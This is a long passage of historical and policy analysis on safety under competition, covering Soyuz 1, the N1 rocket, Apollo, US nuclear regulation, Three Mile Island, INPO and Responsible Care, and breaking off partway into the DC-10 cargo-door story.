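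The official investigators concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the parachute container. None of the three earlier flights could have revealed this. Two never got as far as opening a parachute, and the third had lost its cabin air through a hole, so nothing squeezed the container. Four drop tests had also gone well. Some engineers privately blamed factory workers, who they said had baked the capsule's protective coating without covering the containers, leaving the insides rough and sticky. On either account, Siddiqi points out in The Space Review, Soyuz 2 had the same defect. Its crew of three would almost certainly have died too if they had launched, so the jammed solar panel probably saved them.

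Nobody who objected to the Soyuz 1 launch had suspected the parachute, so in that narrow sense the crash was a mistake. But sending up a man after three failures was a gamble, and an uncrewed flight with an intact cabin might well have exposed the fault. Mishin said in 1990 that officials had always hurried his staff, but he denied that deadlines had caused any errors, arguing that no supervisor would have approved a system he doubted. He had an obvious interest in denying it. Siddiqi gives a management culture that discouraged dissent at least as much weight as the schedule.

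A more dramatic version of the story is still popular. In *Starman*, Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony describe a ten-page memo in which Gagarin urged officials to stop the flight. They also write that Komarov flew to keep Gagarin, his backup, from dying in his place, and that American listeners heard him cursing in rage as he fell. According to Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*, the memo and the sacrifice rest on the word of one former KGB officer, whom Doran and Bizony may never have met. The three overruled officials are much better evidence of dissent than the memo. Recordings of Komarov's conversations with the ground contradict much of the rest of the story. He was calm up to the last contact, when he reported that everything was in order. Nobody knows what he said after that, because the fire destroyed his tape recorder and the main radio antennas were on the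 lines of parachutes that never opened.

### Two pauses and an untested rocket

NASA flew no crew for more than 20 months after the fire. Engineers gave the capsule a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who could advise NASA but not overrule it. Apollo 7 carried the first crew in October 1968, and Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline.

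NASA stopped crewed flights for safety and still won the Moon race, but the Soviet Union had stopped too for all but the first three months of NASA's pause. NASA's win therefore doesn't show that a racer can stop while its rival keeps going and still win. During their own pause, Soviet engineers made the parachute container wider and conical, polished its walls and began photographing the packing of each parachute. Their next crewed flight came 18 months after Komarov's death and two weeks after Apollo 7.

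NASA's pause also covered only flights with people on board. In November 1967 NASA launched the first Saturn V, the rocket for the Moon missions, and two months later it tested the lunar module, the craft that would land there. Both were behind schedule in any case, so much of the work on the capsule was done while the programme was waiting for them.

Soviet designers meanwhile took a different kind of risk with their own Moon rocket, the N1. Its first stage had 30 engines that had to fire together. NASA had a stand in Alabama where it could test-fire the whole first stage of the Saturn V. According to *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011), the memoir of a deputy to the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, a similar stand for the N1 would have cost about 100 million roubles and taken at least three or four years. Korolev refused to build it. His head of testing, Leonid Voskresenskiy, was so angry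 that he threatened to have nothing more to do with the rocket.

In a conversation that Chertok reconstructed from memory, Korolev said that he understood the benefits of the stand, but that they could not ask for one if they wanted the N1 at all. Chertok's colleagues knew that even well-tested engines had been failing at least twice in every 100 launches, and the N1 had 42 engines on its three main stages. If each had a 2% chance of failing, at least one would fail on 57% of flights. The engineers therefore designed a system to detect a failing engine and shut it down before it exploded.

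The N1 flew four times, always without a crew, and failed every time. The first launch, in February 1969, lasted 69 seconds. The second, on 3 July, rose about 600 feet and fell back on the pad. It exploded with the force of about 250 tons of TNT, according to Air & Space. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon 17 days later. After two more failures, in 1971 and 1972, the Soviet government cancelled the programme in 1974.

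Skipping the stand may have saved very little time. By the estimates Korolev gave Chertok, ground tests could have begun in 1968 at the earliest, and delays kept the N1 from flying until 1969 anyway. But the builders were already struggling to finish the launch site, and a giant test stand might have delayed it further. Day and Siddiqi attribute the decision to skip the stand to a lack of money. They also describe a late start, feuding designers and a military that did not want to pay for a Moon program, any of which might have lost the Soviets the race even with a well-tested rocket.

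### How much time NASA had to spare

In March 1967, two months after the fire, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets would most likely land on the Moon in 1970 or 1971, and in the second half of 1969 at the earliest. By April 1968 their best guess was 1972. An American landing by the end of 1969 would therefore probably beat the Soviets by a year or more, and the expected margin grew while NASA was rebuilding its capsule. Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, still warned in a memo quoted by The Space Review that the Soviets might speed up if they noticed American delays, though someone wrote beside the warning that they might not.

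NASA would probably have stopped after the Apollo 1 fire even if it had believed it was behind, since it had no capsule fit to carry anyone. The Soviet programme offers some evidence for this, because its leaders did believe they were behind, and they still stopped crewed flights for a year and a half after Komarov died on Soyuz 1. Being behind seems to have mattered most before the accident, when a pause was still optional and neither side chose one. The Soviet leaders flew Soyuz 1 after three failures, when a racer with a comfortable lead would have found it much easier to accept another test.

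The goal of the race also made stopping easier. Kennedy's goal included bringing the astronaut back safely, and either country would have lost the prestige it was racing for if a second crew had died. As in the two-maker example with full liability, most of the damage from a failure fell on the racer that caused it.

NASA was willing to take large risks after the pause. In August 1968 its managers began planning to send Apollo 8, only the second Apollo flight with a crew, to the Moon. They did this mainly because the lunar module was late and they did not want to waste the flight. But the CIA had also warned in April that the Soviets would probably try to send a crew around the Moon, partly to make Apollo look less impressive. It is hard to say how much such warnings influenced NASA. The Space Review notes that historians long knew what Apollo's leaders had decided but lacked detailed records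 of why.

The Saturn V had flown only twice, and on the second flight two engines had shut down early and another had failed to restart. Without a lunar module, Apollo 8 would also have no spare engine to bring the crew home. But NASA's engineers traced the faults and tested their repairs on the ground, and managers waited for Apollo 7 to succeed before committing to the lunar flight. Borman and his two crewmates orbited the Moon on Christmas Eve 1968.

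The Soviet Union had a capsule that might have carried the first crew around the Moon, though not into lunar orbit. In September, one flew around the Moon with tortoises on board. In November, another, Zond 6, lost its cabin air on the way back and crashed when its parachute failed, which would have killed a crew. Out of caution, Soviet officials kept their cosmonauts on the ground and lost the chance to beat Apollo 8 around the Moon.

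## The American rush to build nuclear power plants, in the 1960s and again since 2025

In the 1960s, the American companies General Electric and Westinghouse were racing each other to sell nuclear power plants. They already dominated the market for turbines and other heavy electrical equipment, and each wanted to dominate the reactor market too. But they had few customers, because coal and oil were cheap and most power companies were in no hurry to try something new. In 1962, only six privately owned nuclear plants, all fairly small, were supplying electricity in the United States.

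### Selling reactors at a loss

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. This was called a turnkey contract because the buyer would only have to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric expected to lose money on the deal but hoped it would convince other buyers that nuclear power could compete with coal, according to *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history that the American nuclear regulator sponsored but did not control.

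Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped in 1966. Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts 14 turnkey plants, so even a total loss of $200 million would be about $14 million a plant, or a fifth of the Oyster Creek price. According to Devanney's *where did the turnkey contracts go*, the companies accepted such losses partly to secure profitable fuel contracts.

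The strategy worked. Power companies had ordered 22 reactors in the eleven years to 1965. They ordered 68 in the next three years, and a record 44 in 1973. The price war was only part of the reason. Demand for electricity was also doubling about every ten years, and the public was growing less tolerant of coal smoke.

The reactors also became much bigger, because large plants cost less to build per unit of power. By the late 1960s the makers were selling designs of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had experience running one much larger than 200. They scaled up from the smaller plants on paper and added wide margins for error. Builders of coal plants had scaled up the same way since the 1950s, apparently with success, but their largest new units were starting to disappoint. Oyster Creek began commercial operation only in 1969, after the government had approved the construction of 38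 larger reactors, so their designers could learn nothing from how it ran.

### A regulator with two jobs

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the nuclear industry and to make sure that its plants were safe. The AEC gave more attention to encouragement. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. The regulatory staff grew by only 60% between 1964 and 1971, to 540 people, while many applications arrived for ever larger plants. Other parts of the AEC saw some advantage in keeping the regulatory staff small and busy, since zealous regulators might have interfered with their projects.

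The bigger reactors created a new safety problem. After a reactor shuts down, the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat, and without cooling water the fuel can melt. In small plants, engineers expected the containment building, a strong shell of steel or concrete, to hold even a melted core. In 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, pressed the AEC to study whether containment would still hold in large plants. Because it might not, safety came to depend on emergency cooling systems that would flood the core if a pipe broke.

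Nobody had tested an emergency cooling system at full scale. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tried one on a model core about nine inches tall. Steam blocked the emergency water, and most of it ran out through the break that had drained the model. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but the AEC's evidence that one would work was little better. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged them, and in January 1972 the AEC opened national hearings.

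The hearings ran into 1973 and filled more than 20,000 pages of transcript. The AEC's own experts caused most of its embarrassment. Two members of its regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against the interim rules in an internal memo, and their superiors had overruled them. Researchers at the AEC's laboratories testified that they did not trust the computer calculations behind the rules. So specialists inside the AEC knew the evidence was thin while it was licensing plants that depended on these emergency cooling systems.

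At the end of 1973, the AEC lowered the maximum fuel temperature it would allow in such an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (1,204°C). Tests on a small working reactor began only in late 1978, and they suggested that the fuel would stay cooler than calculated. The gamble on emergency cooling therefore seems to have succeeded, but the industry had sold well over a hundred reactors before anyone could know that. Walker notes that Congress blamed the AEC for delaying vital safety research in favour of other projects.

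By 1973 even the AEC's leaders agreed that another agency should regulate the industry. Reactor makers and power companies, which had once feared that an independent regulator would be too strict, now hoped it would win back public trust and issue licences faster. In October 1974 President Ford signed the law creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened the following January under William Anders. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the new agency would leave the same people in charge, and nearly all of its 2,000 staff did come from the AEC.

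By then the rush was over. The 1973 oil crisis had made borrowing expensive and slowed the growth in demand for electricity, and power companies ordered only 11 reactors from 1975 to 1978. The NRC inherited many half-built plants whose designs the AEC had already approved.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Westinghouse and a smaller rival, Babcock & Wilcox, sold a type of reactor in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressuriser controls the pressure, and a relief valve on top opens if the pressure gets too high. On 24 September 1977 this valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. As the pressure fell, water in the system turned to steam and pushed up the water level in the pressuriser. The reactor was losing water through the valve, but the operators thought it had too much and cut back the emergency cooling.

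About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, the operators closed a second valve behind it. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* credits an operator named Mike Derivan with working out what was wrong. The reactor was also running at only 9% of full power, so its fuel gave off little heat.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually known as the Kemeny Commission, traced what happened to this warning. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the near miss, but neither told other plants what their operators should do. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in a memo that they had been lucky and strongly urged the company to send its customers clear instructions. Colleagues worried that the new instructions might cause other problems, and the question was still unsettled when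 the accident happened.

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was another Babcock & Wilcox model, of about 900 megawatts, and had been in commercial service for three months. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. The pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, although it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

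Emergency pumps started automatically two minutes later. The operators saw the level in the pressuriser rising, as at Davis-Besse, and sharply cut the flow from the pumps. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Water kept escaping. After more than an hour the main cooling pumps began to shake, because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam, and by 5.41 the operators had turned off the last of them. The top of the core then boiled dry. Somebody closed the second valve at 6.22, but it was too late to save the reactor, and about half of the core melted.

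The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The NRC estimated that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about one millirem, less than that from a chest X-ray.

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the equipment at Three Mile Island was good enough that, without the human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. It found fault with the companies' management and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as well as the operators. Witnesses kept using the word "mindset", and an NRC director used it five times at one hearing. After years without a serious accident, people in the industry had become convinced that the plants were safe enough, much as NASA's managers later took past flights as proof that the shuttle's O-rings would hold.

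The mindset affected which accidents people prepared for. The hearings of 1972 and 1973 had dealt mainly with the sudden break of a large pipe, which automatic systems have to handle almost entirely. A small leak develops slowly, so operators have time to make it better or worse. An NRC study had estimated in 1975 that small leaks were more likely than large breaks to melt the core, but training and regulation still concentrated on large breaks.

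### How much of this was competition?

The bidding war helped fill the country with large reactors before anyone had much experience with them, and their size made emergency cooling so important. The surge in orders also stretched the AEC's safety staff. Both effects outlasted the rush. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, says that the NRC had known about many of the weaknesses for some time but had not considered most of them important.

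Competition had much less to do with the later steps. Babcock & Wilcox gained nothing over General Electric or Westinghouse by leaving its engineer's memo unanswered. A letter to its customers would have cost almost nothing, and hardly anyone was buying reactors by 1978. A state monopoly could have made the same mistakes with the warning light and the training. Competition partly explains why big plants were running before people understood them well, but it does little to explain why the operators never received a warning that already existed in writing. The industry lacked a reliable way to pass on lessons from one plant to another, and after the accident it set up its own inspection body partly to provide one.

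### Racing to the Fourth of July

American power companies ordered very few reactors in the decades after Three Mile Island. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders intended to start another boom. The administration wanted more electricity, including for AI data centres, and wanted to catch up with Russia and China, which were building most of the world's new reactors.

One of them, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on extending the life of an existing one within 12. It also gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. Another order created a pilot programme at the Department of Energy, with the goal of starting a chain reaction in three new reactors by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. Companies in the programme need the department's approval but not an NRC licence. The department also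 promotes nuclear power, so for these test reactors one agency is again both promoter and regulator, as the AEC was.

Four reactors met the deadline. Antares, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy started theirs in June, and Aalo Atomics followed early on 4 July itself, eight months after breaking ground. The Department of Energy (2026) called the result a shining example of how regulatory reform can speed up innovation. It was an achievement that many sceptics had not expected. But Aalo's test, like those of Antares and Valar, was at "zero power", meaning the reactor sustained a chain reaction while producing almost no heat. Such a test checks the physics of the core but reveals little about whether the cooling works, which was the problem at Three Mile Island.

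The NRC moved more slowly. According to agency announcements republished by Newsroom America, a broad overhaul of the reactor rules was still a proposal in September 2026. The first major change became final on 22 October. It lets companies use results from government test reactors when they apply for a commercial licence, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

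A week later the NRC set schedules for hearings at which opponents can challenge a licence. These hearings had often taken years. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most should now take about a year. The hearings will also start before the NRC's staff have finished their technical review. The rule does not change the standards for getting a licence.

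In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had raised the problem of melting cores in 1966. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, such as those arising from "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The committee's chairman supported the change, which seems sensible for a tenth copy of a familiar design, provided that somebody reliable decides which designs are familiar. The 1960s reactors looked like larger versions of a known design, but the committee's most useful warning was about what the extra size had changed.

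### Is faster licensing less safe?

Slow licensing also does harm, because while a plant waits for approval, its owner pays interest and coal or gas plants keep polluting the air. Congress told the NRC to work faster in 2024, before the executive orders. Newer designs may also be safer. The pilot reactors are tiny compared with a 1,000-megawatt plant and contain far less radioactive material. Many advanced designs can shed heat without pumps, so an operator who misread a gauge would do less harm. Starting with small test reactors is also an improvement on the 1960s, if companies run them long enough to learn from them before selling bigger ones.

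The new programme covers large reactors as well as small ones. *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (Patteson, 2026) reports on the pilot's success, and the accompanying video describes a plan to lend $17.5 billion towards ten large reactors.

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) make the critics' case at length in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They argue that AI companies want power sooner than anyone can safely build reactors. Nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, while the companies hope for 5 to 50 extra gigawatts by 2028. Guerra and Khlaaf expect this gap to put pressure on regulators to approve new designs too quickly. The four pilot reactors show that a small test reactor can be built in much less than ten years, but they do not show that a commercial plant can.

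Guerra and Khlaaf also object to the order's instruction to reconsider the basis of radiation limits. Regulators assume that every dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The cancer estimates for the Windscale fire use the same assumption. Scientists disagree about whether it holds at very low doses, but the critics' stronger argument is that nobody has a well-tested rule to replace it.

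They also worry that companies have begun using AI to draft licensing documents, because even a small mistake could have serious consequences. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but engineers come to understand a plant partly by working out the argument that it is safe, and a company may lose some of that understanding if it hands over the writing, even if the drafts are perfect. At Three Mile Island, the operators had procedures to follow but did not understand what the reactor was doing.

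The most serious criticism concerns the NRC's independence. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that the orders make the NRC consult the Departments of Energy and Defense about radiation limits, although both have reasons to want AI, and the power for it, quickly. In June 2025 President Trump also dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the President had given no cause. When Congress created the NRC, it meant to prevent presidents from removing commissioners at will. An 18-month deadline need not lower safety if the NRC can reject an application that is not ready in time, but that is harder for commissioners who may lose their jobs for doing it.

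## How the nuclear industry came to inspect itself after Three Mile Island

In 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island, the American power companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The Kemeny Commission's investigation helped push them into it, but they also acted out of self-interest, because another bad accident could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. Even the best-run company therefore depended on the worst-run one to operate safely. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, is named after this predicament. Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, it describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards.

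The power companies all faced this hazard, and they gave up fairly little by agreeing on a common rule. In 1979 most of them were monopolies in their own areas and sold electricity at prices that state regulators set, so a company lost no customers by helping another run its reactor.

### How the inspections work

INPO practises industry peer review, in which experts from a company's competitors inspect its plants. It describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. In a full review, a team of about 18 to 25 people watches the plant's staff at work and sees how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. A smaller team visits midway between full reviews. INPO's reviewers compare the plant with the best practice in the industry, which is often stricter than the legal requirements that the NRC's own inspectors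 check.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The company's chief executive hears the result in person, and at a yearly conference INPO's president has shown the chief executives how their plants compare. Outsiders never see the grades. Members may not pass on INPO's reports or use them in lawsuits or to gain a competitive advantage. This secrecy is meant to help people speak more frankly to inspectors, because their words can't end up in court.

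The main exception is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the companies jointly own. It receives the reports and looks for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant. This lets it base its terms on how a company operates, as the careful insurer does in the two-maker example.

INPO also tries to make sure a warning like the one from Davis-Besse reaches every plant. A company must file a first report on the most urgent events within six working days. INPO looks for lessons that apply elsewhere and sends them to its members, who must act on the recommendations in its two most serious classes of report. Inspectors check at their next visit that members have done so. A separate board accredits each company's training programmes, reviews them every six years, and can put a poor one on probation.

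All this costs about $110 million a year, or a little over $1 million for each American reactor. INPO has about 375 staff, some of them on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months, and in 2025 it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments. Engineers who spend a week inspecting another company's plant also bring ideas back to their own.

But INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. If a member ignores it, INPO's chief executive can appeal to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. If a company does not report a broken rule to the NRC, INPO will make sure the NRC learns of it.

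### Peach Bottom

INPO's inspectors found early that Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, was badly run, but for more than two years they could not get its operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to fix the problems. INPO's president, Zack Pate, later described this history in a letter to the company's board. The company's chief operating officer, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

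In December 1984 the inspectors found declining performance and supervisors who were unwilling to confront poor work. After the next inspection, a year later, Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5. The company's managers were defensive. In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to see the two top executives privately. That October the inspectors noticed some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

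The NRC's early warnings were no more effective. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and complained of complacency, and in November its chairman met privately with the chief executive. The insurer had arranged in 1984 to receive every INPO report on the company's reactors, so it too had access to the bad grades.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' behaviour to the company's managers, without result, and then went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours.

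Witnesses told the company's investigators about video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months, which goes back to about when INPO raised the plant's grade. INPO had correctly diagnosed slack management, but operators are unlikely to doze in front of an inspector, and only people who were there every night discovered how bad things were.

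After the shutdown the company mostly blamed the operators. Pate told a committee of its board in August 1987 that headquarters had not changed its approach and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. When its team presented the findings of a follow-up visit to headquarters, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised that the company had just reorganised. In December his deputy resisted letting INPO see the company's internal investigation, then gave way. It was a seven-inch stack of interview records with no analysis.

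Pate sent his letter, dated 11 January 1988, to the committee, with copies for every director. He called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs, but apparently nobody at headquarters. He also asked the company to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin sent the letter to the NRC eighteen days later and wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility. In its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the NRC also faulted the plant's managers and headquarters.

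The second of the two reactors did not restart until December 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record $1.25 million fine. That total was more than a thousand times the fine of June 1986.

INPO seems to have gained real influence over Philadelphia Electric only when the Peach Bottom plant was shut and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. Until then, the executives could tolerate a bad grade that hardly anyone else knew about. People who lived near the plant had no way of learning that the industry's own inspectors had put it in the lowest category. The NRC could have closed the plant at any time, but its warnings also failed until it did.

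### Fewer emergency shutdowns

When something goes wrong in a reactor, operators or automatic systems can stop the chain reaction within seconds, which engineers call a scram. The number of scrams is a common measure of how smoothly plants run. American reactors each averaged several a year in the early 1980s and now average fewer than one. In 2024, however, INPO noticed an increase, which it traced to equipment including turbine generators and main transformers.

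INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell point out that after Three Mile Island the NRC also demanded better control rooms and more training, inspected plants more closely, and in the late 1980s kept several shut for years. Many reactors were new in 1980, and their crews had more to learn. Companies also lose money whenever a reactor stops, so they already had a reason to prevent scrams. Since the whole industry joined INPO, there are no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

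The question matters to anyone who wants to copy INPO. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), for example, draws lessons from it for AI companies. The chemical industry provides a better test of self-regulation because many companies stayed out of its scheme.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies faced the same problem as reactor owners, because most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices on matters such as pollution,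 plant safety and emergency planning.

But nobody inspected the companies. Each one assessed its own progress once a year and sent in the result, signed by its chief executive. Each also chose its own targets, so a company could satisfy part of the pollution code by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a company for falling short, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another.

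King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate.

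Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and in the main comparison they then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this test was weak because few companies changed status. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, perhaps because the programme drew critics' attention to them. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more honestly.

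Companies also chose whether to join, which makes the programme's effect harder to measure. If those with the hardest pollution problems were the most eager to join, members would compare badly with non-members even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would affect whether a company joined without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. For example, strict rules on a company's plant in New Jersey might make joining cheaper for the whole company, because it has to clean up there anyway, but should not change what its plant in Louisiana emits.

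By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of that decline. The estimate depends on the assumption that cleaner methods developed at one plant do not spread to the company's other plants, which is doubtful. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a slightly smaller sample and mostly found no difference. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme failed to reduce its members' pollution than that it increased it.

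The programme may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. In another 2013 study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that members had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

King and Lenox blamed the weakness of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, on its lack of penalties. They contrasted it with INPO, which had the NRC behind it as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Peach Bottom case supports their explanation. INPO also has a different purpose. It stays out of public campaigns and lobbying for nuclear power, while the chemical association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation. An association concerned mainly with its industry's reputation can try to change public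 opinion instead of reducing pollution.

The chemical industry tightened the programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that from 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an independent body. This fixed the most obvious weakness, that a company could be the only judge of its own work. The two pollution studies cover only the years before these changes, so they are not evidence against self-regulation with outside checks.

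### Reactors that had to compete

From the late 1990s, many American states stopped setting the price that power plants charged for electricity. About half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated companies to independent producers that sold power in a competitive market. Some politicians feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by measuring how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and subtracting the change over the same years at the rest, which stayed under the old rules. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new NRC rule.

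Hausman found fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions at the reactors that changed hands, and lower radiation doses for their workers. These reactors also produced much more electricity. Hausman suggests that both results came from a stronger incentive to keep the reactors running. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner makes a large profit on every hour of operation and loses it whenever the plant stops. Under the old rules, an outage lost companies less money because regulators let them recover their costs through their prices.

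Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. So competition may not have made the reactors safer, but neither study found that it made them more dangerous.

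This is reassuring about competition but less so about races, because the new owners sold the same product from existing plants and none of them gained anything by finishing first. Hausman also warns that her explanation depends on a regulator willing to close unsafe plants, because the threat of closure makes carelessness expensive. An owner about to retire a reactor has fewer future profits to protect and might skip repairs. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so her data cover small failures, which probably rise and fall with that risk but might not.

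### Fukushima

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended INPO's methods to other countries. Power companies founded it in 1989, three years after the explosion at Chernobyl, for much the same reason that the Americans had founded INPO. The Tokyo Electric Power Company was a member when a tsunami flooded its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and disabled the cooling, and three reactors melted down.

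In 2008 the company's own engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, whose defences were designed for less than six. Managers asked for more research and left the defences as they were. WANO's inspectors were poorly placed to object, because they concentrated on how well the staff ran a plant and largely took its design for granted. The plant would have lost its power supply when the water came in, however well trained its staff were.

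Japan also had no strong regulator to back WANO up, even if WANO had pressed the company privately about the sea wall. The nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement much like the American one before 1975, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2012 accused the regulator and the company of collusion. After the accident, WANO widened its reviews to cover plant design and preparation for severe accidents, and in 2012 Japan replaced its regulator with an independent one.

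## The DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the late 1960s, two American companies were racing to sell almost the same airliner. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 and Lockheed's TriStar were both wide-bodied jets with three engines, and the market barely had room for both. The DC-10 began carrying passengers in August 1971, eight months before the TriStar, whose engine maker, Rolls-Royce, had gone bankrupt during development. The DC-10 outsold the TriStar, and Lockheed eventually stopped making airliners. But the DC-10's cargo door was dangerous, and people at McDonnell Douglas, a supplier and the regulator knew this for almost two years before the door caused a disaster.

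### A door that could look locked

Many aircraft doors open inwards, so cabin pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, which saved space in the hold but meant only its latches kept it closed. An electric motor turned the latches, and a baggage handler then pulled down a handle that slid locking pins into place. If the latches had not turned far enough, the pins should have blocked the handle. But the rods connecting the handle to the pins could bend, so a baggage handler using enough force could close the handle on a door that was not properly latched, and the warning light in the cockpit would go out as usual.

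If the door blew open at altitude, air would rush out of the hold while the cabin above was still at full pressure. The difference could push down the cabin floor, which held the cables that controlled the tail. McDonnell Douglas had seen the floor give way in 1970, when a cargo door burst open during a pressure test on the ground. It then added a small vent to the door, which was supposed to keep the cabin from pressurizing unless the latches were secure. But the same handle closed the vent, so a bent rod could defeat this safeguard too.

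On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged the controls, but the pilots landed by varying engine power. All 67 people on board survived.

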